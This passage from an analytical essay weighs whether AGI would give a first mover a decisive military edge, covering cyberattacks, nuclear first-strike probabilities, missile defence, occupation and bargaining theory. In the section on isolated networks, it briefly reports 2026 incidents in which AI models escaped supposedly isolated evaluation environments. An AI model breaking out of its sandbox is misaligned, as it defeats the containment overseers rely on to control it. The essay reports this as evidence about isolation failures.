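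Fearon also notes that hacking can make a government doubt its own forces. If both sides are good at it, neither can be sure that the enemy hasn't sabotaged its missiles or radars, so a complex attack becomes riskier to start. He allows that this would change if one side's AGI could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the enemy's systems. He says this could greatly help that side's conventional forces, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether such a capability is realistic.

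### How isolated the isolated networks are

Weisiger's best argument against a disarming cyberattack is that an AGI couldn't reliably get around an air gap. The incidents of 2026 mostly support him, although they also show how isolation can fail. The testers believed they had cut the Claude models off from the internet, but they hadn't. Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the models had actually been isolated.

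In another case, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment by themselves. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A program can leave over a network only if a connection exists, so this was presumably a failure of software barriers, not of an air gap.

A large organisation may not know about all of its connections to the outside. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems. If each had a 1% chance of an overlooked outside link, there would be a 78% chance that at least one had one. A single link might not give an attacker much, but an air gap protects a country only if somebody keeps checking for such links.

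People can also carry software into computers that aren't connected to the internet. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no such connection. It succeeded against one plant after long preparation, which is consistent with Weisiger's claim that no *reliable* method exists.

Nuclear forces can't be completely isolated, because submarines and mobile launchers have to receive orders by radio or sound. Fearon thinks there is probably a way to protect these links, for example by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The weapons themselves are harder to attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are not networked and that their missiles can run on 1950s technology.

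### Whether AI will make software safer

Today an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of it. Burdette and colleagues at RAND think AI could start to reverse the attacker's advantage. According to ScienceBlog's summary of their report, AI could help programmers write code with far fewer flaws. They see one new danger, that an enemy could take over the AI guarding a network and use it to control the whole network.

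Suppose a country's software has 1,000 flaws and human attackers find 1% of them, or ten. If AI removes 90% of the flaws but the attacker's AGI finds 10% of the remaining 100, the attacker still has ten. The defender gains only if AI's ability to remove flaws improves faster than its ability to find them. But defenders might be able to remove every flaw from a small, very important program, and then an attacker would find none, however intelligent its AGI.

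Old software will take years to replace, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. The first state to build AGI might therefore get it when its rivals are most exposed, which is a good reason to expect serious cyberattacks early on. These could do great harm to a country without nuclear weapons, especially if an invasion followed within days. But a nuclear power could still have its missiles after losing much of its electricity.

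### What a nuclear first strike would have to achieve

Fearon's chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, is the fullest argument that AGI would not change this, and he means it to apply to today's AI and superintelligence as well. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons transformed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea, with 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite safe from invasion.

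To undo this, AGI would have to let an attacker destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they launch, or stop nearly all of them in flight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might do this in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Missile submarines are probably the hardest target. A submarine can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the defender could jam the sensors, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

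Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Winter-Levy thinks AI is much better suited to finding these trucks, because the task is largely to recognise patterns in vast numbers of satellite images. The attacker would not need to know exactly where each truck was, since it could bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads.

The size of that area depends heavily on the missile's flight time. A land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. In that time, a truck driving at 50 km/h could get anywhere within 25 km of where a satellite saw it, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 220 square kilometres. The defender can undo much of this reduction by driving the trucks faster, because doubling their speed quadruples the area. It can also hide the trucks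 under netting or build decoys, neither of which requires AGI.

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks that a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to interfere with nuclear command, but that it might only delay retaliation while the attacker searched for the other side's weapons.

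### The arithmetic of near-certainty

Fearon argues that all these attacks would have to succeed at almost the same moment. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of destroying all ten, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one survives.

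| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one of ten survives |
|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 98% | 18% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

By Winter-Levy's figures, one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with a 98% chance of destroying each submarine would therefore face almost a one-in-five risk of retaliation that could destroy most of its large cities.

A first strike also depends on a long chain of sensors, computers, missiles and people. If the chain had 1,000 steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. For all of them to work 99% of the time, each step could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts.

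Engineers can improve on this by adding backups. If every step had an independent backup that was just as reliable, all 1,000 would succeed 99.9% of the time. Backups work for radios and computers. They would partly work for missiles, since the attacker can aim several at each target, but they don't help with a submarine nobody has found.

Fearon adds that nobody can test the whole attack, so nobody could reliably estimate its chance of success, even with AGI. He is right about the whole attack, but a state can test some parts. It could follow enemy submarines in peacetime for years and check its tracking whenever one returned to port. If it made 300 such checks without a failure, it could be about 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1%. During the Cold War, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach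 the open ocean. But the peacetime record would not show what the enemy would do in a crisis, when it might send more submarines to sea and use decoys it had kept secret.

### When failures are not independent

More seriously, the calculation assumes that each submarine's chance of survival is independent of the others', when one scientific breakthrough might expose them all. Suppose a new type of sensor has a 98% chance of finding all ten submarines and a 2% chance of finding none because the enemy has learned to fool it. Each submarine still has a 98% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 18% to 2%.

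Anyone who relies on Fearon's argument should worry most about this possibility. Having more submarines would not reduce the danger, because the same sensor would find the extra ones too. Nuclear powers with several kinds of weapons already have some protection, since a method that finds submarines may not find trucks or aircraft. Britain has less because it relies on submarines alone.

However, the rare failure would be much worse. A failure usually leaves one submarine when the attempts are independent, but if they all depend on one sensor and it fails, all ten survive, with up to 2,000 warheads between them. The attacker would also have to know that the chance of success really was 98%, while the enemy would be trying to make a useless sensor look as if it worked.

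Edward Geist and Blumenthal have argued that AI could help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that Geist thinks the same kind of deception could help nuclear deterrence survive. Geist also argues that even the best computers can't combine all the sensor data, but Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far himself. The deception argument is more convincing, because an attacker who finds 12 submarines when the enemy has ten can't ignore the extra two, and one who finds ten can't be sure they are all real.

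How soon the defender learns of a breakthrough may matter as much as how good its decoys are. Winter-Levy points out that if AI simply got much better at analysing data a state already collected, other countries could not see the change. For months or years, the attacker might then be able to find weapons that the defender thought were safe. Filling the ocean with sensors would give the defender far more warning. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any such lead short-lived. A fast intelligence explosion is also dangerous because the new methods could arrive before the defender had time to respond.

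### Missile defence and the cost of a shield

A state with a good missile defence would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground. Today's systems would probably stop a single long-range missile, but not hundreds travelling at 20 times the speed of sound among decoys that cost much less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy says Americans are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop an attack by North Korea, but not one by Russia.

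Even an excellent missile defence would leave a serious risk. If one surviving submarine launched 200 warheads and the defence stopped 95% of them, about ten would get through. If the defence had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one got through.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the strongest case that AI could change this. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country. That country could then afford large constellations of satellites that use radar and lasers to look for submarines and trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would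 let it use smaller warheads, which he thinks would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions and so weaken the taboo against nuclear attack.

Pimpale's main idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender can't afford to keep stopping missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the attacker would be the one outspent.

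That example works only if interceptors become 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold reduction, which would make an interceptor cost the same as the missile. His evidence for the tenfold reduction is incomplete. Research and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the cost of building the rockets by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects savings there, because a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He also thinks there is more waste to cut in military products than in commercial ones.

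However, the defence would only have to deal with the missiles that survived a first strike. If the strike destroyed 90% of them, a much richer country could afford an unfavourable ratio against the rest. Pimpale is therefore right that several moderately good systems could together do what none could do alone. But they would take years to build, in full view of the enemy. He thinks a lagging country that responded by building more missiles would eventually lose the spending race, but that country would have time to look for other answers.

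### Other ways to deliver a bomb

A nuclear power could respond by no longer relying on missiles that fly predictably through space. Fearon points out that it could use missiles that change course in flight, launch underwater drones near ports, or hide weapons on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.

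A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities in advance. Fearon observes that smugglers move huge quantities of drugs despite every effort to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. An aggressor could likewise hide drones near its victim's bombers or missile trucks.

Goldstein and Salib describe some even more dangerous responses. A government that feared a sudden attack on its leaders could give more officers the authority to launch. It could build a dead-hand system that fired unless someone regularly sent a code to stop it. A weak state might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping to punish everyone with the resulting nuclear winter. Missile defence could not stop this, because the state would not need to launch any missiles.

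These measures would make accidental nuclear war much more likely, but they would also make a disarming strike much harder. A frightened government without AGI could adopt several of them fairly quickly, and an attacker would have to assume that the government might have done so in secret.

### An AGI that can do anything

Fearon expects people who believe in a decisive advantage to answer each countermeasure by imagining a more powerful AGI. He compares this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, if an AGI could take over the enemy's nuclear command network, the enemy could isolate the network. If the AGI could then brainwash or blackmail the people who run it, Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do. Similarly, if an AGI could build a perfect missile shield, the enemy could smuggle its bombs in. If the AGI could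 also detect all the smuggling, Fearon says, "that would really be something."

He concludes that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody could trust any government with it, including their own. The sensible policy would then be to stop all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary, rather than try to build it first.

This is a good objection to people who invent a new power for AGI whenever an old one meets resistance, but it doesn't show that any particular power is impossible. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake in discussing AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second is to assume it will be godlike. They are unsure whether AGI could neutralise nuclear arsenals. If it did, they write, the country that had it could demand tribute from other nations or annex large parts of the world.

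Fearon's argument is also open to a version of his own objection. The defender in his examples always thinks of the right countermeasure, builds it in time and makes no mistakes. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to protect its submarines in the 1960s but was still slow to make them quieter. However, a defender who makes mistakes will usually survive them if the attacker can't be sure what they are.

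### What nuclear weapons protect

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and war between nuclear powers to an auction. The side losing on the battlefield can always raise the risk of nuclear war, so the side willing to run the greater risk tends to win.

Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. An attacker that values a piece of territory at 5 should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 5% to get it, because a 95% chance of gaining 5 roughly balances a 5% chance of losing 100. A defender that values the same territory at 20 should accept a risk of up to about 17% to keep it. The defender can therefore accept a greater risk than the attacker, even if the attacker's drones have destroyed the defender's army.

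AGI could change the bidding without completely disarming the defender. If it helped the attacker destroy enough of the defender's weapons to cut the attacker's own losses from 100 to 20, the attacker should accept a risk of up to 20% and would outbid the defender. Whether leaders would think this way has long been disputed. Many academics believe that once a few warheads are sure to get through, the rest hardly matter, but American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy considers this a political question that technology can't settle. If the American view is right, Weisiger and Fearon have set the standard for a useful first strike too high, though the attacker would still have to know how many warheads would survive.

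The auction also shows that nuclear weapons do little to protect things their owner doesn't care much about. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win such wars more easily and start more of them, while leaving nuclear powers' own territory alone. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon also accepts that the first state to use AGI well in battle might seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

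Nuclear weapons don't always deter fairly serious attacks on the country that owns them. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, India attacked infrastructure linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. Pakistan did not respond with a nuclear strike.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The others have to rely on their own conventional forces, on distance, or on an ally's promise to risk nuclear war for them. A first mover that could never safely attack Russia or the United States might still attack a country without nuclear weapons if it believed no nuclear power cared enough to stop it.

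## What victory would gain, and whether leaders would attack anyway

Even if an attacker with AGI beat the army of a country that had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it, the attacker would still have to use that victory to achieve its aims. Weisiger thinks this would remain difficult, as it was for the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq.

### What the attacker needs from the people it has beaten

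Both wars began with quick success. The Taliban lost Kabul in 2001 about five weeks after the American bombing began, and American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. The United States then tried to build new governments that Afghans and Iraqis would staff, obey and defend. That effort took many years, and in Afghanistan it failed completely when the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

Most aggressors want something simpler than to reform the society they defeat. The less an attacker needs from the defeated population, the less useful Afghanistan and Iraq are for predicting whether it would succeed.

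| What the attacker wants | What it needs from the population | Are Afghanistan and Iraq a good guide? |
|---|---|---|
| A new political system | People to run it, obey it and defend it | Yes |
| A different leader | Officials and soldiers who obey the new leader | Partly |
| Working industries | People who keep doing their jobs | Partly, unless machines can do the work |
| Land | Very little, if the people submit or leave | No |
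| The destruction of an army or a weapons programme | Nothing, until they start to rebuild | No |

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 with hardly any fighting and has never faced a large insurgency there, partly because many of the people living there sympathised with Russia. But a conqueror that wants only the land can also drive the inhabitants out, as conquerors have often done.

An attacker can destroy something without anyone's cooperation, but the result may not last. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

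The more than 13,000 AI-aided American strikes on Iran in 2026 caused destruction on a much larger scale. But the number of strikes doesn't show whether Iran's government gave up anything that mattered to it. Iran also retaliated by bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

An attacker that wants to occupy a country might use machines to police the population. The US Army's counterinsurgency manual of 2006 gave a rough minimum of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq's population of about 27 million, that comes to 540,000, roughly three times as many troops as the United States ever had there. The rest had to come from allies and from Iraqis whose loyalty was often doubtful. If machines replaced all 540,000 and one person could supervise 110 of them, the occupier would need only about 5,000 supervisors on duty at a time and would not need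 local police.

The machines would also have to identify the right people to arrest. Suppose 20,000 people in a population of 20 million belong to the resistance. A system that recognises 99% of them, but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, will pick out about 20,000 resisters and 200,000 innocent people. Arresting them all would probably create more resisters than it removed. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, about nine out of ten suspects would be resisters.

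AGI might reach that level of accuracy, because an occupier can make hiding much harder than it is on a battlefield. The occupier can put cameras on every street, register every phone and stop people at checkpoints. Weisiger does not discuss this kind of occupation, and Afghanistan and Iraq are poor evidence about it.

Conquered people have usually had some power over their conquerors, who needed their work. Robots and AGI could take that power away. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Today an invader would need Taiwanese engineers to run the chip factories. An invader with AGI might not need the engineers, but the factories would have to survive the invasion and foreign companies would have to keep supplying them.

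Weisiger expects resistance to harden if people suspect that propaganda comes from an AGI. Fearon, in the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, thinks AI propaganda would mostly produce scepticism and division. He considers it fanciful that an AGI could quickly get a huge majority to believe whatever its owner wanted. But propaganda that divided people without persuading them could still help an occupier, because people who distrust everyone find it hard to organise a resistance.

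An occupier's willingness to stay also matters. The United States left Afghanistan partly because Afghan politics mattered little to most Americans. A government that regarded the conquered land as its own would probably stay longer, especially if it was losing machines instead of soldiers.

### Why states usually settle

Even a war that gains something can be a bad choice, because the attacker might have got most of it without fighting. Fearon started from this point in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", where he asked why states fight when both would save lives and money by agreeing on the likely result beforehand.

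The bargaining model that showed how robots could make war more likely rests on the same reasoning. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 to each side, but the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger state can expect 50 from a war and the weaker one 30, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. The range is 20 wide because the two sides together save 20 by not fighting.

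If AGI raised the stronger state's chance of winning to 90%, the range would move to between 80 and 100. The weaker state would have to give up much more, but both states would still prefer a settlement to war. So a decisive advantage doesn't lead to war by itself, as long as both sides know about it. Fearon gives two main reasons why bargaining can still fail.

One reason bargaining can fail is private information. Suppose the stronger state has secretly used AGI to raise its chance of winning to 85%, while its rival still believes the figure is 60%. The stronger state will demand at least 75, but its rival will offer no more than 70. In this example, bargaining fails whenever the stronger state's estimate of its own chances is more than 20 percentage points above its rival's.

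The stronger state could tell its rival how strong it is, but the rival would suspect a bluff. Strength that comes from AI is especially difficult to prove. A government can fly new bombers past foreign diplomats without making the bombers less useful. But if it demonstrates that it can shut down a rival's air defences, the rival will fix the flaw.

Sarah Kreps, in the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, thinks AGI could reduce such disagreements. She imagines governments and companies running separate simulations under shared rules, so that rivals would reach similar forecasts of how a blockade or sanctions would play out. Participation would be voluntary, and nobody would have to reveal how their systems worked. This might prevent some misunderstandings about how a rival would react. It would do less to resolve disagreements about the military balance, because neither side would enter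 its secret weapons into a shared simulation. Kreps accepts that a state that is open about its AI may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival is not.

### A rival that is about to pull ahead

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, which is that a state gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use that power later. Suppose now that the state with a 60% chance of winning has no AGI, and that its rival will have AGI next year, after which the state's chance will fall to 10%. A tenth of the value of what they are arguing over comes this year, and the rest comes later.

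If the state attacks now, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50. If it waits, the rival can expect to get 81 − 10 = 71 of the remaining 90 by going to war, so the rival will leave the state at most 19. Even if the rival gives up everything this year, the state will get at most 10 + 19 = 29 by waiting, so it does better by attacking.

Both states would be better off with a permanent deal that gave the declining state between 50 and 70. The rival might sincerely promise this, but once it had AGI, nobody could stop it from breaking the promise.

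A smaller change in power would be less dangerous. If the state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, the rival would later be willing to leave the state up to 55, for a total of 65. A peaceful bargain would then be possible. In this example, a bargain becomes impossible only if the state's chance of winning is going to fall below about one in three.

Weisiger's book *Logics of War* (2013) also focuses on commitment problems. It studies why a few wars become much longer and deadlier than the rest. He argues that wars caused by leaders' overconfidence tend to end fairly soon, because the leaders learn from the fighting that they were wrong. The most destructive wars tend to begin when a state attacks because it expects to decline. Its leaders have large aims and keep to them even when the war is going badly. The country they attack may also conclude that its enemy is aggressive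 by nature and refuse to negotiate at all.

The same author nevertheless considers preventive war over AGI unlikely, as long as policymakers share his view of how little the first mover would gain. In the example, he expects the state's chance of winning to fall to something like 50%, not 10%, so governments that agree with him would find no reason in his book to attack.

However, leaders might have to be very confident that Weisiger is right before they would hold back. Suppose the declining state thinks AGI will probably leave its chance of winning at 60%, but might cut it to 10%. If it expects its rival to be as generous as possible afterwards, it will attack only if it thinks the drop to 10% is more than 53% likely. If it expects its rival to take everything it can get, it will attack if it thinks the drop is more than 9% likely. So a government that thought Weisiger was 90% likely to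 be right might still start a preventive war, and his book suggests that such a war could be terrible.

These figures assume that the losses from a war are only 10. A war between nuclear powers could cause losses many times greater than the value of what they were fighting over, and attacking would then make no sense on any of these beliefs. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Scepticism about superintelligence will also do less and less to prevent war if AI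 keeps improving.

Rendall and colleagues also mention a more hopeful possibility, that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, for example by helping to monitor an arms control agreement. That would address the underlying problem, but the arrangement would have to be working before either side got far ahead.

### Attacks short of war

A state can try to slow down a rival without starting a war. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, lists sabotage, cyberattacks, threats and the assassination of researchers alongside missile strikes. The targets could include laboratories, chip factories, power lines and the AI models themselves.

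Some of these attacks are hard to deter because a state loses little by trying them. Governments usually discourage an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, but Mueller points out that this works only if the attacker would lose a lot by failing. If stopping a rival's AGI is worth 40 to a state, and it spends 1 on a secret operation with a 5% chance of success, its average return is 2. The state would have reason to keep trying, even though 19 out of 20 operations would fail.

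Threatening retaliation has a different weakness, because the victim of a secret attack may not know whom to punish. Such an attack would be much less destructive than a war, but a government that discovered it might respond with something worse. Mueller's third option is to make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology.

He also gives reasons why China might not want to stop American AGI. Chinese leaders may expect to copy it and use it better than the Americans do, in which case sabotage would only delay China. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

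In an August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, argues that the United States should plan for extreme measures if China is about to build AGI, including cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres. According to the article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*, Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

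William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called the idea of striking data centres over what they might do in future "the height of recklessness". But if the argument about commitment problems is right, a government that was convinced of a decisive advantage would also consider it reckless to wait.

For now, CNAS recommends a scenario exercise, not an attack. Many readers got the news from blunter articles, such as *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). An official in Beijing who saw only that headline might think an attack was closer than it is. The CNAS report also finds that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, has not yet made AGI its main goal and may never do so. Americans who assume that China is racing towards AGI could be making a similar mistake.

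### Racing because the other side might

Belief in a large first-mover advantage can also make the race more dangerous. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this for RAND as a game between two countries. Each chooses either to keep a normal pace or to go faster and put less effort into safety.

The first country to build AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If only one country speeds up, the slower one's chance of building AGI first falls from 0.5 to x. If either speeds up, both lose c because of the extra risk of accidents, misuse or conflict. A country whose rival keeps to the normal pace therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by speeding up, but loses c.

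Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. A country that speeds up alone then gains 0.25 × 80 = 20, before subtracting the cost. The table shows what each country can expect if the cost is 10 and if it is 30.

| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one speeds up | 70 for the faster, 30 for the slower | 50 for the faster, 10 for the slower |
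| Both speed up | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, but when both speed up, each ends up with 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both stayed at the normal pace. When the cost is 30, neither country gains by being the only one to speed up, so both can stay at the normal pace. But if one expects the other to speed up, it will do the same.

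Weisiger in effect argues that A and B are closer together than people think. If the first country received 70 and the second 50, speeding up alone would gain a country only 5, less than the cost of 10. Convincing both governments of this would end the prisoner's dilemma, but not necessarily the race, because each country would still speed up if it expected the other to. Abraham and colleagues conclude that each country would also need a way to check what the other was doing.

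In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Suppose a country that speeds up alone has a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives in that round, and loses 2 if it doesn't, because rushing has made its ordinary AI products less profitable. Keeping to the normal pace is the better choice only while the chance of AGI arriving in that round is below about 17%. An agreement that holds for years could therefore fail shortly before AGI arrives, when it matters most.

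The model assumes both countries have the same information and see the risks the same way. Real governments may disagree about all of these numbers, and each has to guess what the other believes.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to stop weapons programmes that inspectors later found no longer existed. Weisiger uses the war to show how little a military victory can achieve, but it is also an example of leaders attacking over a technology their enemy did not have. Iraq was far weaker than the United States, and leaders would presumably be more careful with a peer, but AI is harder to inspect than a chemical weapons plant.

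Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the speed of progress towards AGI and the effects of having it matter more for peace than the actual speed and effects. If so, governments could fight because they feared a disarming strike, even if Fearon is right that AGI would never make one possible.

The unjustified fears that Rendall and colleagues describe could make states quicker to attack. Suppose that in a crisis, a government thinks it would lose 40 by striking first and 100 if its rival struck first, while neither would lose anything if both held back. It will strike if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival is about to. If it then wrongly comes to believe that AGI has made a first strike so effective that it would lose only 10 by going first, it will strike if it thinks the chance is above 10%. Its rival can work this out and so has more reason to strike first itself,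 which in turn gives the government more reason to fear an attack.

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody can be sure how far others have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other's intentions and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would therefore prefer AGI to arrive fairly quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress.

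She wrote this in 2025, when she expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. The systems of late 2026 suggest a much shorter wait, which by her argument should be good news. But the uncertainty may not end when AGI arrives, because its arrival may be too gradual for outsiders to detect as easily as they can a nuclear test.

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and rapid change makes international crises more likely.

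Openness can also make a commitment problem worse, which Kreps does not fully address. A government that can see that its rival will have AGI in six months has a stronger reason to attack than one that is only guessing. Openness does help with private information, because two states that can see each other's progress are less likely to disagree about who would win. It is therefore safest when neither side is about to gain a large lead.

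Weisiger and Fearon both hope that sober analysis will calm these fears. Fearon writes that if he is right, the United States has less reason to take "costly or extreme policy measures" to stop China from getting AGI first. That is a good reason to publish such analysis, and it could still help because even Rendall and colleagues, who are far more worried than Fearon, agree that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

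But an argument that convinces only one government may not achieve much. If American leaders decide that AGI isn't decisive while Chinese leaders think it is, China still has a reason to strike first, and the United States still has to fear that it will. The country in the lead would also struggle to convince its rival, since it would say its lead was harmless whether or not this was true.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy that doesn't depend on settling the argument. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever builds AGI first. In the commitment example, the declining state had to attack because its chance of winning was going to fall from 60% to 10%. If better defences limited the fall to 40%, a peaceful bargain would be possible again. The declining state could prepare these defences without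 its rival's agreement and without trusting any promise about how the rival would use AGI.
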